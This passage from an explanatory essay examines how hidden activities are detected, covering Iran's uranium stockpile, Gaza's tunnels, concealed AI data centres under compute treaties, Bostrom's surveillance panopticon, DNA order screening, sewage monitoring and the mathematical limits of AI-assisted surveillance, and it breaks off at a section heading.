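A stockpile is much easier to hide than the plant that made it. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60% on 13 June 2025, the day Israel began bombing its nuclear sites. Inspectors had verified all but eight kilograms of it. The stockpile would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Iran stored it as uranium hexafluoride, which in solid form would take up about 130 litres, less than a bathtub holds. For safety, though, Iran has to divide it among many small cylinders.

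The inspectors left Iran that month and have not returned to the bombed sites. In June 2026 the IAEA could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was. Satellite pictures had shown regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored some of the 60% material, but they cannot show what a lorry is carrying. In February the agency had also reported regular activity at the bombed enrichment plants, and Bloomberg Government's *Iran Seen Carrying Out Activity at Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026) noted that inspectors did not know what it was.

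The agency also can't find one of the plants Iran has declared. Iran announced a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is in the tunnels.

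Inspections would probably help more here than better sensors. Inspectors had a precise figure for Iran's stockpile because they had measured the material, sealed it and kept checking the seals. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that four Western governments complained on 19 November that the agency had "lost continuity of knowledge" for a year and a half. They said nothing technical was stopping inspectors from returning. Pressing for access has sometimes had the opposite effect. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that when the agency's board passed a resolution on Iran in November 2025, Iran formally cancelled an agreement on how inspections would resume.

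### The tunnels under Gaza

Gaza covers only about 365 square kilometres, and Israel has watched it for years with drones, cameras, informants and telephone intercepts. Even so, in January 2024 Israeli officials told The New York Times that Hamas had between 560 and 720 kilometres of tunnels, or one and a half to two kilometres for every square kilometre of land. The estimate a month earlier had been about 400 kilometres.

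Israel knew that Hamas had a tunnel network under Gaza, but not where much of it ran. Hamas put entrances inside houses and other buildings, where aircraft could not see the digging. Ground-penetrating radar reaches only a few metres in damp or clay soil, and the pipes, cellars and vibrations of a crowded city make tunnels harder to detect. Sensors worked better close to the digging, in the underground barrier that Israel finished along the border in 2021, but the attackers on 7 October 2023 crossed above ground.

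During the Gaza war, Israeli troops found tunnels largely by searching for shafts, questioning prisoners and reading captured documents. Hamas still held some hostages underground for up to two years, in a territory that Israeli forces had partly occupied and could search on foot.

### What gave the sites away

Hardly any of these sites were found by a distant sensor detecting a running machine. A defector and a convoy of lorries exposed Iraq's programme. Photographs from an official's computer identified Syria's reactor, and excavation drew attention to Fordow. Engineers can muffle a machine or bury it deeper, but they still need workers, lorries, electricity and specialised parts, and more of each as the project grows. The leak rates discussed earlier for conspiracies suggest that a site with 5,000 employees is far harder to keep secret than a cell of five.

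This list is seriously biased because it contains only sites that somebody found. A small workshop that employed four brothers and left no spoil heap might still be running undetected.

### Hidden AI data centres

AI computing is a useful test of this pattern because researchers have estimated how detection of a hidden data centre changes with its size. Several proposed treaties would limit the computing power anyone could use to train advanced AI, and a state that broke one might hide a data centre. Researchers measure a data centre's capacity in *H100-equivalents*, each equal to the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip.

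*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides enforcement into monitoring known data centres, tracking new chips and finding hidden sites. It concludes that finding hidden sites would fail first as violations needed less computing. Satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment outside | Where else it is common |
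|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of American commercial buildings |

A 10-megawatt data centre needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor. Among American commercial buildings of up to about 18,500 square metres, 3% have a cooling tower. If every 10-megawatt data centre had one, seeing a tower on a building in this size range would give a likelihood ratio of about 33, or five bits of evidence. That alone is far from enough to identify a data centre in a country with millions of buildings, but the towers would be unusually large for the building, and other features can add to the evidence. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, by the Federation of American Scientists,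 lists electrical substations and evenly spaced rows of backup generators. For a 100-chip site, which fits in a 12-metre container, an air-conditioning unit gives a ratio of only about 2.3, or just over one bit.

The 10-megawatt threshold comes from one open study. Its image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which used between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Because the sample included only four small sites, the true detection rate for such sites could still be as high as about 50%. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort might reveal smaller facilities and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than the public.

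Electricity records are better at revealing large data centres than small ones. A data centre draws nearly constant power day and night, unlike most offices. The world has roughly 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to visit. But millions of medium-sized commercial customers use about as much power as a 0.1-megawatt data centre, and some of them, such as cold stores and telephone exchanges, also run day and night.

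All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. A state could put the substation indoors, as some operators in hot countries already do, or generate power on the site so that nothing appears in a utility's records. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that they cannot rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state actively conceals them, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They add that what active concealment could achieve is very uncertain and needs more study.

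Sales records give a rough upper limit on how many AI chips could be hidden. Epoch AI, a research group, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the remainder and leave about a million unaccounted for. A million chips would fill ten sites of 100,000, or 10,000 containers of 100. One treaty they reviewed, proposed by Scher and colleagues in 2025, would require monitoring of clusters as small as 16 H100 chips. None of the physical detection methods Koopmanschap and Barten considered comes close to finding a cluster that small.

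### Data centres on the seabed

The sea looks like a good place to hide a large data centre because it provides free cooling and blocks the view from above. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines a hypothetical cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents drawing 150 to 200 megawatts, in 75 to 100 steel pods about 35 metres down. Nobody has built anything close to this. Microsoft's largest experiment, off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, used 0.24 megawatts.

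All that power ends up as heat in the water. The rise in temperature is approximately

ΔT = P / (c × v × w × d)

where P is the power, c the heat needed to warm a cubic metre of seawater by one degree, v the speed of the current, w the width of the cluster and d the depth over which the heat mixes. With 200 megawatts, a width of 100 metres and a mixing depth of 10 metres, a current of 0.17 metres a second keeps the rise to 0.3°C. Sea temperatures naturally vary by at least that much, and coastal currents are usually faster. In a calm lake the rise could be between 0.7°C and 2.4°C, which a satellite might notice.

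The cluster would also hum, because transformers vibrate at twice the frequency of the electricity supply. Teague and colleagues estimate that an underwater microphone could detect the hum from about 5 to 20 kilometres away. The American network that tracked Soviet submarines could detect less than a watt of sound from several hundred kilometres away, but it relied on a deep layer of the ocean that carries sound unusually well, which shallow coastal water lacks. A foreign navy would therefore probably have to put its microphones inside the other country's territorial waters, which extend 22 kilometres from the coast. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequency, so someone would then have to send an underwater drone to identify the source.

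Building the cluster would be much harder to conceal. The pods would have to come from yards that can make submarine hulls, and only about 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines. Perhaps 20 to 30 ships can lay the heavy power cables, and satellites can follow these ships even when their crews switch off the tracking signals. But a state that laid its cable before the treaty began, or passed it off as part of a wind farm, might avoid suspicion.

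The chips in an underwater data center would start to fail. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour. Many repairs require a person to unplug a part or clean a connector, which nobody can do inside a sealed pod on the seabed. The operator would need a very large number of spares or regular visits by crane barges, which satellites could see.

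Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would find it easier to use a mine or an ordinary industrial building, where technicians could arrive by car and equipment in ordinary lorries. Even there, the state would need chips from very few suppliers. TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, and three companies make the fast memory that goes with them. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore trust tracking each chip from the factory more than searching for buildings. Tracking would not cover the roughly one million chips that may already have no known owner.

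## Would monitoring everyone stop a catastrophic technology from being used?

Tracking AI chips is feasible because only a few companies can make them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) considers a much harder case, in which anyone could make a weapon of mass destruction from ordinary materials.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are mixed or moderately harmful ones, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and could not uninvent the technology if it did.

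A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found "easy nukes", which anyone could set off by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Governments could not keep the method secret, because other scientists would soon rediscover it. Nor could they remove all the glass, metal and batteries. Sooner or later some people would destroy cities out of hatred, for ransom, or to see what happened.

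Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or something about as bad. In the semi-anarchic default condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, the world can't reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary widely. A few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

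### The high-tech panopticon

Bostrom describes a surveillance system that might be needed to stop people who would use a catastrophic technology. He calls it a high-tech panopticon, after an 18th-century prison design that let a guard watch any inmate.

1. *Record.* Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. People may take it off only where other sensors can watch them.
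2. *Classify.* The tag uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI works out what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other clues.
3. *Review.* If the software detects something suspicious, an official at a monitoring station watches and listens.
4. *Respond.* The official can ask the wearer to explain or to show more, or send an inspector, the police or a drone. Someone who ignores repeated warnings may be arrested.

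Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1% of global output. The $140 is a hypothetical figure, not an estimate of what the tags would cost today. For 8.3 billion people, the total would be about $1.2 trillion a year, or 38 cents per person per day. Staff wages might be a noticeable share of this. If the software wrongly flagged each person once a month and each review took five minutes, the stations would need about 4.6 million full-time officials.

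The tags would defeat many of the hiding methods described so far. The state would not need to break encryption, because it could see what people typed and read. It would hear plotters talking in person and follow them into an underground workshop. But it would still have to infer what people intended, and developing a weapon in a laboratory may involve much the same movements as developing a vaccine.

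Bostrom does not recommend building the panopticon, though some critics treat it as his plan for the world. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. His main claim is that if mass destruction became easy enough, a general defence would require watching everyone in real time, and in some cases a world authority strong enough to make every state do so. He concludes that this is a reason to favour stronger surveillance and global governance, but does not judge whether it outweighs the reasons against them.

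Bostrom suggests starting with much narrower measures, such as tracking important biological materials and equipment, checking the customers of biotechnology suppliers, vetting some laboratory staff, and favouring research that protects people over research that endangers them.

He only considers two harsher policies. One is locking up anyone who seems to have more than a 1% chance of attempting to destroy a city, which could mean jailing 100 innocent people for every real plotter. He thinks the public would probably support this after losing a few cities. The other is building the surveillance system in advance, because a dangerous discovery might give only hours or days of warning, and leaving it mostly switched off. He acknowledges that this risks "turnkey totalitarianism".

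### Stopping every attempt

The three independent tests in the earlier example caught 97% of plotters, which would be an excellent result against ordinary terrorism. But if one successful attack would be a catastrophe, the state has to stop every attempt. If it catches each attempt independently with probability *p*, its chance of stopping all *n* is *p*^*n*. With a 97% chance of catching each, its chance of stopping all of 100 attempts is only about 5%. To have a 99% chance of stopping all 100, it must catch each with a probability of about 0.9999, which means missing only about one attempt in 10,000.

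| Chance of catching each attempt | Chance of stopping all 10 | All 100 | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | Almost zero |
| 97% | 74% | 5% | Almost zero |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. If one in a million people worldwide made one attempt each, there would be about 8,300 attempts. A 99% chance of stopping them all would require a failure rate of no more than about one in 800,000 attempts.

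At that standard, even a small gap in coverage matters. North Korea has about 0.3% of the world's population. If it stayed outside the system and its people were as likely as anyone else to attempt an attack, the system could catch at most 99.7% of attempts worldwide. Bostrom argues that if one release of a pathogen could kill billions, the world could not allow even one state to lack adequate safeguards.

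Surveillance doesn't need to be nearly as reliable if each successful attack does less harm. Suppose each of the 100 attempts would destroy one city. Catching 97% of them would reduce the expected loss from 100 cities to three, though the chance of losing none would be only 5%. If civilisation could survive losing ten cities, the same system would protect it more than 99.9% of the time.

These figures assume independent misses. A single blind spot could let through every attempt that used a particular method. Suppose there were a 3% chance that the system had a blind spot covering all 100 plotters, and that it otherwise caught everyone. It would stop them all 97% of the time and none of them 3% of the time, so the expected number of successes would still be three. If one success were enough to cause the catastrophe, this would be far better than independent misses. If each attack would destroy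 one city, it could be far worse, because all 100 cities might be lost together.

Longer preparation also gives the state more chances to detect a plotter. If it had a 5% chance of doing so each day, it would detect 99.99% of plotters who needed six months, 30% of those who needed a week and 5% of those who needed a day. The six-month figure is optimistic, because software that mistakes a plotter's work for vaccine research one day will probably do so again the next. With easy nukes, the only suspicious step might take a few minutes, and the police would have to arrive before the plotter finished.

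Deterrence reduces the number of attempts. If fear of getting caught put off 90 of the 100 plotters, a system with a 97% chance of catching each of the remaining ten would have a 74% chance of stopping them all. But those ten would probably be the most determined and careful. If the system had only a 90% chance of catching each one, its chance of stopping them all would fall to 35%. Bostrom argues that deterrence alone can't be enough against a sufficiently destructive technology, because some attackers would go ahead even if they were certain to be caught.

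He makes a similar argument about persuading people not to want mass destruction. Nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation with a technology that doesn't exist yet, and it might be one or thousands. If the number is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range, such as 1 to 10 or 10 to 100, halving the number of willing attackers lowers the risk by only about 5% or 10%. The same reasoning applies to catching them. If there are a million willing attackers and the number required could be anywhere from one to a million, stopping 97% of them would lower the risk by about a quarter, and stopping 99.99% would lower it by two thirds.

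### How many people would try?

The assumed number of attempts, 100, may be far too high. Very few people want to kill millions, and those who do may lack the skill, money or helpers. Aum Shinrikyo had money, scientists and a biological weapons programme, but its biological attacks are not known to have killed anyone. If only one attempt in ten would succeed without surveillance, a system that caught 97% of attempts would have a 74% chance of preventing all 100 from succeeding.

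Bostrom replies that a black ball could remove these obstacles. Aum's failures are little evidence about a weapon that needs no skill. There is no good way to estimate how likely such a weapon is. In *Which Future?* (2026), the physicist Michael Nielsen argues that it is better to ask how vulnerable the world is than whether the hypothesis is true, because the answer changes as technology and institutions change. He thinks it very likely that superhuman AI would discover cheap and simple means of mass destruction, but says that people's intuitions about this depend heavily on their professional background.

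The number of would-be attackers may also depend on how a state treats people. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism creates a significant share of them. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who turns against humanity after Red Guards beat her father to death. A novel is weak evidence, but the concern is reasonable. Still, a system that caught 97% of attackers would reduce the number of successful attacks unless it created more than 30 new attackers for every existing one.

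Ćirković would rather map possible technologies in advance, so that researchers could identify and avoid the dangerous ones. That might help governments decide what to control. But a detailed map would be very useful to an attacker, and Bostrom notes that risk assessment can itself create dangerous information.

### Tyranny and the people in charge

A state with these powers could also use them against its opponents, perhaps for ever. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) quotes the researcher Steven Feldstein's warning that even democracies with strong oversight often fail to protect individual rights in their surveillance programmes. The paper argues that a lasting surveillance regime could count as an existential catastrophe, which includes the permanent loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction.

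History strongly supports the objection that total surveillance could enable tyranny. The Khmer Rouge killed at least a fifth of Cambodia's people in under four years, and no private group has done anything comparable to a whole country. Bostrom acknowledges the danger but replies that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a more brutal one built in a panic after an attack, and that even a somewhat higher risk of tyranny might be worth accepting.

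Whether monitoring everyone is worth the risk of permanent tyranny depends heavily on how well the system works. Suppose there is a 10% chance this century of a technology that 100 people would try to use, any one of whom could devastate civilisation. A system that caught 97% of attempts would lower the risk of devastation only to about 9.5%. If tyranny were as bad as devastation, raising its probability by half a percentage point would cancel that benefit. A system that caught 99.99% of attempts would lower the risk of devastation to about 0.1%, so it could be worth having even if it raised the risk of tyranny by several percentage points.

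Individual watchers could also be dangerous. If one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, a staff of 4.6 million chosen at random would include four or five of them. One of them might ignore alarms triggered by an accomplice, or learn to make a weapon by watching the laboratories that study it. Vetting would remove some of these people, but Robert Hanssen spied from inside the FBI for years. Hackers might also steal the recordings.

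In Bostrom's panopticon, software and human supervisors watch the officials. He also suggests sending an anonymised clip to 100 random citizens and passing it to the authorities only if at least ten think it needs investigating. This would make it harder for one corrupt official to hide an alarm, but would do little against a government that controlled the software choosing the clips.

### Defence and control of materials

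Many critics would rather make attacks harder to carry out or easier to survive. Nielsen compares this with fire safety. Societies keep most fires small with a combination of fire-resistant materials, alarms, building codes and fire brigades, rather than by trying to make matches safe. He suggests that buildings could also protect people from airborne disease. He repeats a half-serious observation that high-security laboratory space costs only a small multiple of San Francisco property, at very roughly $1,000 a square foot.

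Defence of this kind may not be cheaper than surveillance. Nielsen reports that the United States spent more than $300 billion on fire safety in 2014. That is over $900 per person, more than six times the price Bostrom imagined for the panopticon. But fire safety protects against accidents as well as arson, and cleaner air would reduce ordinary illness even if nobody released an engineered virus.

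Defence doesn't require finding the attacker, and it can make missing some attackers tolerable by reducing the harm from each successful attack. Controlling materials has worked fairly well against nuclear terrorism. Bostrom argues that neither approach works against every threat, because no country can control materials found in every kitchen and there may be no affordable protection against some weapons.

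Monitoring everyone would not prevent every kind of catastrophe. Bostrom notes that watching citizens would not stop two nuclear powers from attacking each other, and he also describes experiments that might cause a disaster by accident. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, Manheim considers how a complex society could collapse through interacting failures, with no plotter to catch.

### Can monitoring be private?

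Some writers hope to avoid choosing between safety and privacy. In the 2018 talk *The future of surveillance*, Garfinkel explored whether surveillance could become more useful without becoming more harmful. Bostrom mentions "structured transparency", in which several independent bodies must agree before a system can operate and each official sees only the information needed for a particular decision.

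Cryptography can enforce some of this. Suppose the police want to know which phones were near two different crime scenes. Normally they would collect every number from both places. Instead, two independent bodies could each hold one of the lists and a secret key. Each scrambles its own list with its key, then they swap lists and scramble each other's. Much as in the key exchange described earlier, the same number gives the same result whichever key is applied first. The two bodies can then find the matching entries and unscramble only those, so neither has to see the rest of the other's list in readable form.

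Private monitoring still produces false alarms, because hiding the data doesn't change the likelihood ratio. In the 100-million example, a private version of the single test would still flag about a million innocent people, but officials wouldn't see the other 99 million people's records. This makes monitoring everyone less intrusive, but it doesn't reduce the burden of investigating the people the software flags.

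Narrow alarms work much better when the target is easy to define, such as a phone that was at two crime scenes or a known dangerous gene. If a worldwide system wrongly flagged only one person in a million each day, it would raise about 8,300 false alarms a day, and each person would have about a 3% chance of being flagged by mistake over 80 years. Many people might accept that rate, but nobody knows how to define "planning a catastrophe" precisely enough to achieve it without missing most of the plots.

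Secrecy can also hide mistakes and abuse. If outsiders can't see the data or the search list, they can't easily tell whether the software missed a plot or somebody added the opposition's phones to the list. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calls for "provably beneficial surveillance", with strong guarantees that it will suppress catastrophic risks and protect liberty. In his 2026 essay, he says this isn't possible with current understanding, though he finds several of the ideas promising.

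### Screening DNA orders

A narrower kind of monitoring already exists in biology. Many laboratories order custom DNA from companies, which can compare each order with the genes of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Checking orders involves far fewer cases than watching everyone would, and a legitimate researcher can usually explain a suspicious order.

On 5 November 2026 the United States made this screening compulsory for part of the market. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports that researchers with federal funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from approved suppliers that screen orders and customers. The rules take effect in stages over 340 days. Biosecurity experts welcomed them but pointed out gaps, including customers without federal funding and ways of making a dangerous pathogen without synthetic DNA. In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers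 federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, NTI calls on Congress to extend the rules to other customers.

Foreign suppliers are another gap. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) describes similar efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. She suggests that foreign companies may adopt American standards to keep their American customers, which could spread screening faster than a treaty would.

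Biosecurity screening software seems to be improving. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools in the age of AI-assisted*, Horvitz (2026) tested four recently updated tools against AI-altered sequences and found that two worked robustly and the other two improved after upgrades. The paper still concluded that new approaches were urgently needed. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes one possible addition, a Google DeepMind prototype that puts a hidden watermark in proteins designed by AI. A supplier could use the watermark to identify where a design came from, but someone avoiding scrutiny could use a tool that didn't add one.

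Even the field's targets fall well short of catching 99.99% of attempts. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) want more than 80% of companies to screen orders and customers by 2030, and 90% of providers to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90% applies only to companies that screen, a dangerous order sent to a randomly chosen company would have about a 72% chance of being caught. The chance of catching all ten such orders from ten different plotters would be about 4%. The real chances could be higher because the largest companies handle a disproportionate share of orders, or lower because plotters don't choose at random. Monrad and colleagues therefore want to keep plotters from finding out which companies might let an order through.

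After placing an order that screening misses, a plotter still has to make the pathogen work and spread it. Screening is most useful as one obstacle among several. If three independent obstacles each stopped 72% of the attempts that reached them, about 98% of all attempts would fail.

### Watching for the disease

Another kind of monitoring detects outbreaks rather than plotters. Laboratories test sewage for known viruses, which infected people often shed before they see a doctor or without ever feeling ill. In 2022 British scientists found poliovirus in London's sewage, although no one there was known to have been paralysed by it. In New York State the same year, doctors found polio in a paralysed patient before anyone had tested the sewage for it. Tests on stored sewage then showed that the virus had already been circulating.

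Ordinary sewage tests find only the viruses they are designed to find. *Metagenomic* monitoring reads genetic material of every kind in a sample, so it could in principle detect a disease that no one is testing for. But most of what it reads comes from harmless microbes, and a new virus may be too scarce at first to appear. Sewage testing also misses people whose drains don't connect to the monitored sewers.

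Better tests can give earlier warning, but each improvement adds only a limited amount of time. If infections double every three days, a test that is ten times as sensitive gives about ten days' more warning. A laboratory that takes six days to report results uses up more than half of that. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that how AI can expand biosecurity's solutions deserves at least as much attention as how it adds to the threats. Faster analysis would help, provided hospitals, vaccine makers and governments could use the extra days.

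## Which limits would superhuman analysis remove?

In an outbreak, faster analysis gives hospitals a few extra days. Some writers expect it to do far more for a state hunting dangerous people, because many past searches failed when somebody was too busy, had forgotten something or couldn't search the right file.

### The case that AI ends the old limits

Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, argues that the NSA aimed to "collect it all" but could not analyse everything it collected. After spending billions of dollars, the agency could show Congress only that its system had helped to catch one $8,500 donation to al-Shabab, a Somali terrorist group. Ball, a journalist who worked on the Snowden leaks, thinks existing language models could do the missing analysis in real time. On this view, only policy and budgets now prevent governments from carrying out all-pervasive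 surveillance.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman made a more general argument in 2022 about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any mental work a person can. Past dictatorships depended on soldiers, clerks and informers who grew old, changed their minds or took bribes. A regime could instead staff its institutions with AI systems that pursued its goals, and store an exact description of those goals, using error correction to keep the description from changing. Finnveden and his colleagues thought such a regime could last for millions of years.

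Together, these writers describe a watcher that reads everything, forgets nothing, investigates every alarm and never changes sides. Reading everything and forgetting nothing would have helped with several of the missed clues described earlier, such as the neglected cable about al-Hazmi's flight.

Perfect loyalty is harder to count on. A human staff of 4.6 million, the number needed to review the alarms from Bostrom's panopticon, would probably include a few traitors. Identical AI copies would either all be loyal or all be traitors, because they would share any hidden flaw, and a trick that fooled one would fool them all. A state could also let the AI act on its own warnings, which would prevent a sceptical officer from dismissing correct warnings but also from dismissing false ones.

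Ball's main example, a government trying to identify people who organise protests against immigration raids, is also an easier search than one for a rare attacker. The organisers are numerous, post in public and welcome strangers who want to help. Ball may well be right that today's tools could expose them, but as with Rudmin's example of people who wanted the president impeached, finding people who hold a common opinion is little evidence that the same system could find one plotter in a million people.

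### A million alarms at $4 each

Cheap investigation is the strongest part of the case. In the country of 100 million adults, a single test flagged 99 plotters and about a million innocent people, and checking them all at $1,000 each cost about $1 billion. The agents that identified the people behind anonymous accounts cost at most $4 a person. At that price, the state could check everyone flagged for about $4 million, or about $40,000 per plotter. It could also skip the test and check all 100 million adults for $400 million.

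So money would no longer be the obstacle, but the check helps only if plotters' records differ from those of innocent people. The table assumes that the check never clears a real plotter.

| Likelihood ratio of the $4 check | Innocent people still flagged | Share of flagged people who are plotters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,100 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9% |
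| 10,000 | 100 | 50% |

A detective with $1,000 can knock on a door, talk to an employer or look in a garage. The agent's check costs $4 partly because the agent does none of this. If it reads the same records as the original test, it can find only what that test missed in them.

### Twenty-six bits

Suppose the search covers all 8 billion people in the world, and 100 of them are preparing a catastrophe. The odds against a random person being one of the 100 are 80 million to one. Bringing those odds to even takes log₂(80,000,000), or about 26, bits of evidence per person. Reaching 90% precision takes about 29 bits.

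That amount is plausible. The system that linked Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles extracted about 23 bits from ordinary posts for nearly half the people in the test. The London face matcher supplies about 12 bits when it recognises someone on a long watchlist. The courtroom tools that predict violence supply between 1 and 2.6 bits. A state that watched everyone would hold billions of bits on each person, but the result would depend on how many of them concern that person's intentions.

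No analyst can increase that number. Let X be whether someone is a plotter, Y everything the state has recorded about that person, and Z whatever an analyst concludes from Y. The *data-processing inequality*, a basic theorem of information theory, is

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I is the *mutual information*, the average number of bits that one thing reveals about another. The analyst may know everything about chemistry, psychology and past plots. But all the evidence about this particular person has to come from Y.

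When a system flags people, the flag's likelihood ratio therefore can't be higher than that of the most incriminating record that triggers it. Suppose 40% of plotters and one in 10,000 innocent people have the most incriminating record possible. That record's likelihood ratio is 4,000, or 12 bits. A perfect analyst who flagged only people with that record would flag 40 plotters and 800,000 innocent people.

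A message encrypted with a one-time pad is the extreme case of a limit that superhuman analysis would not remove, because the ciphertext contains no evidence about the message's content. A machine buried so deep that its signal disappears into the background is almost as safe from analysis.

The inequality shows that analysis has a limit, but not where that limit is. Nobody has measured how much a lifetime of purchases, journeys and conversations reveals about a person's plans. Existing prediction tools could be missing evidence in these records, just as the older method of matching accounts missed information in ordinary posts that could identify who wrote them. Someone who had seen only that method might have concluded that the posts held too little information. The theoretical analyst also knows exactly how often plotters and innocent people produce each kind of record, while a real one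 would have to learn this from a handful of plotters.

### How long would the state have to watch?

Evidence can build up over time. If the observations are independent, the *Chernoff–Stein lemma* gives the best error rate that any analysis can reach. Let P(x) be the probability that a plotter produces the observation x, and Q(x) the probability that an innocent person does. The average evidence from one observation of a plotter is

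D = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x)/Q(x)]

D is the relative entropy used earlier to measure how well a message is hidden. If the state accepts missing some fixed share of plotters, the lowest possible false alarm rate after *n* observations is roughly 2^(−nD). The state therefore needs about 26/D observations to reach even odds in the worldwide search.

Suppose innocent people do some mildly suspicious thing on 1% of days, such as visiting a certain kind of website.

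| Share of days on which a plotter does it | Evidence per day | Days needed for 26 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 bits | Never enough |
| 2% | 0.0056 bits | About 4,650 (nearly 13 years) |
| 10% | 0.21 bits | About 126 |
| 50% | 2.3 bits | About 11 |

The lemma is exact only for very large numbers of observations, and by the day shown only about half the plotters would have reached 26 bits. The bigger problem is that people's days are not independent. By the earlier rough estimate, a year of daily observations of someone whose habits last about a month is equivalent to six independent ones. At that rate, collecting 126 independent observations would take 21 years.

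A superhuman analyst could combine thousands of signs instead of relying on one suspicious website, and might find that together they give several bits a day. But it would have only four or five days to collect them if somebody decided on Monday to attack on Friday. If the attacker lived exactly as before until the last morning, it would learn almost nothing until then.

### A hidden group among a million people

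Data can also contain an answer that nobody can extract in a reasonable time. The standard example is the *planted clique* problem. In a network of a million people, a coin toss decides whether each pair is linked, except that the members of one secret group are all linked to one another. Mathematicians call such a group a *clique*. The watcher sees every link and nothing else.

Cliques also arise by chance. By the usual rule of thumb, the largest in a network of *n* people has about 2 log₂ *n* members, which is 40 for a million people, but calculating the expected number of cliques directly gives a maximum of about 33. A network of a million should contain about 130 cliques of 33 people, while the probability of even one clique of 34 is about one in 2,000. No analyst, however capable, could therefore identify a secret group of 33, because it would look just like the cliques that arose by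 chance. A secret group of 30 would be hidden among about 40 million billion innocent cliques of the same size.

A group of 40 would be unmistakable once somebody found it, but there are about 10^192 ways to choose 40 people from a million, far too many to try. Researchers instead look for methods whose running time grows only as a fixed power of *n*, the number of people. The known ones work when the group is at least some fixed fraction of √*n*, and √*n* is 1,000 here. An early method needed a group of ten times √*n*, or 10,000 people. By 2015, a very fast method needed only about 607.

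*Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (Kunisky and Mao, 2026) reduced the computing time needed to find smaller groups. Its method counts small patterns of links, such as trees, that a clique makes slightly more or less common than they would be by chance. The table applies the paper's running times to a million people and a computer that performs a billion billion steps a second.

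| Size of the hidden group | Steps with earlier methods | Steps with the new methods | Time with the new methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 607 | 10^12 | 10^12 | A microsecond |
| 332 | 10^18 | 2 × 10^14 | Under a millisecond |
| 152 | 10^24 | 3 × 10^19 | Half a minute |
| 76 | 10^30 | 2 × 10^25 | Six months |

These times are only a rough guide, because they leave out constant factors, which could be large, and the theorems describe very large networks. They still suggest that a fast method could find groups much smaller than 1,000 people in a network of this size. For groups of about 34 people up to a few dozen more than that, the evidence is in the data, but no known method would find it in a useful time.

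### Did the mathematics of 2026 close the gap?

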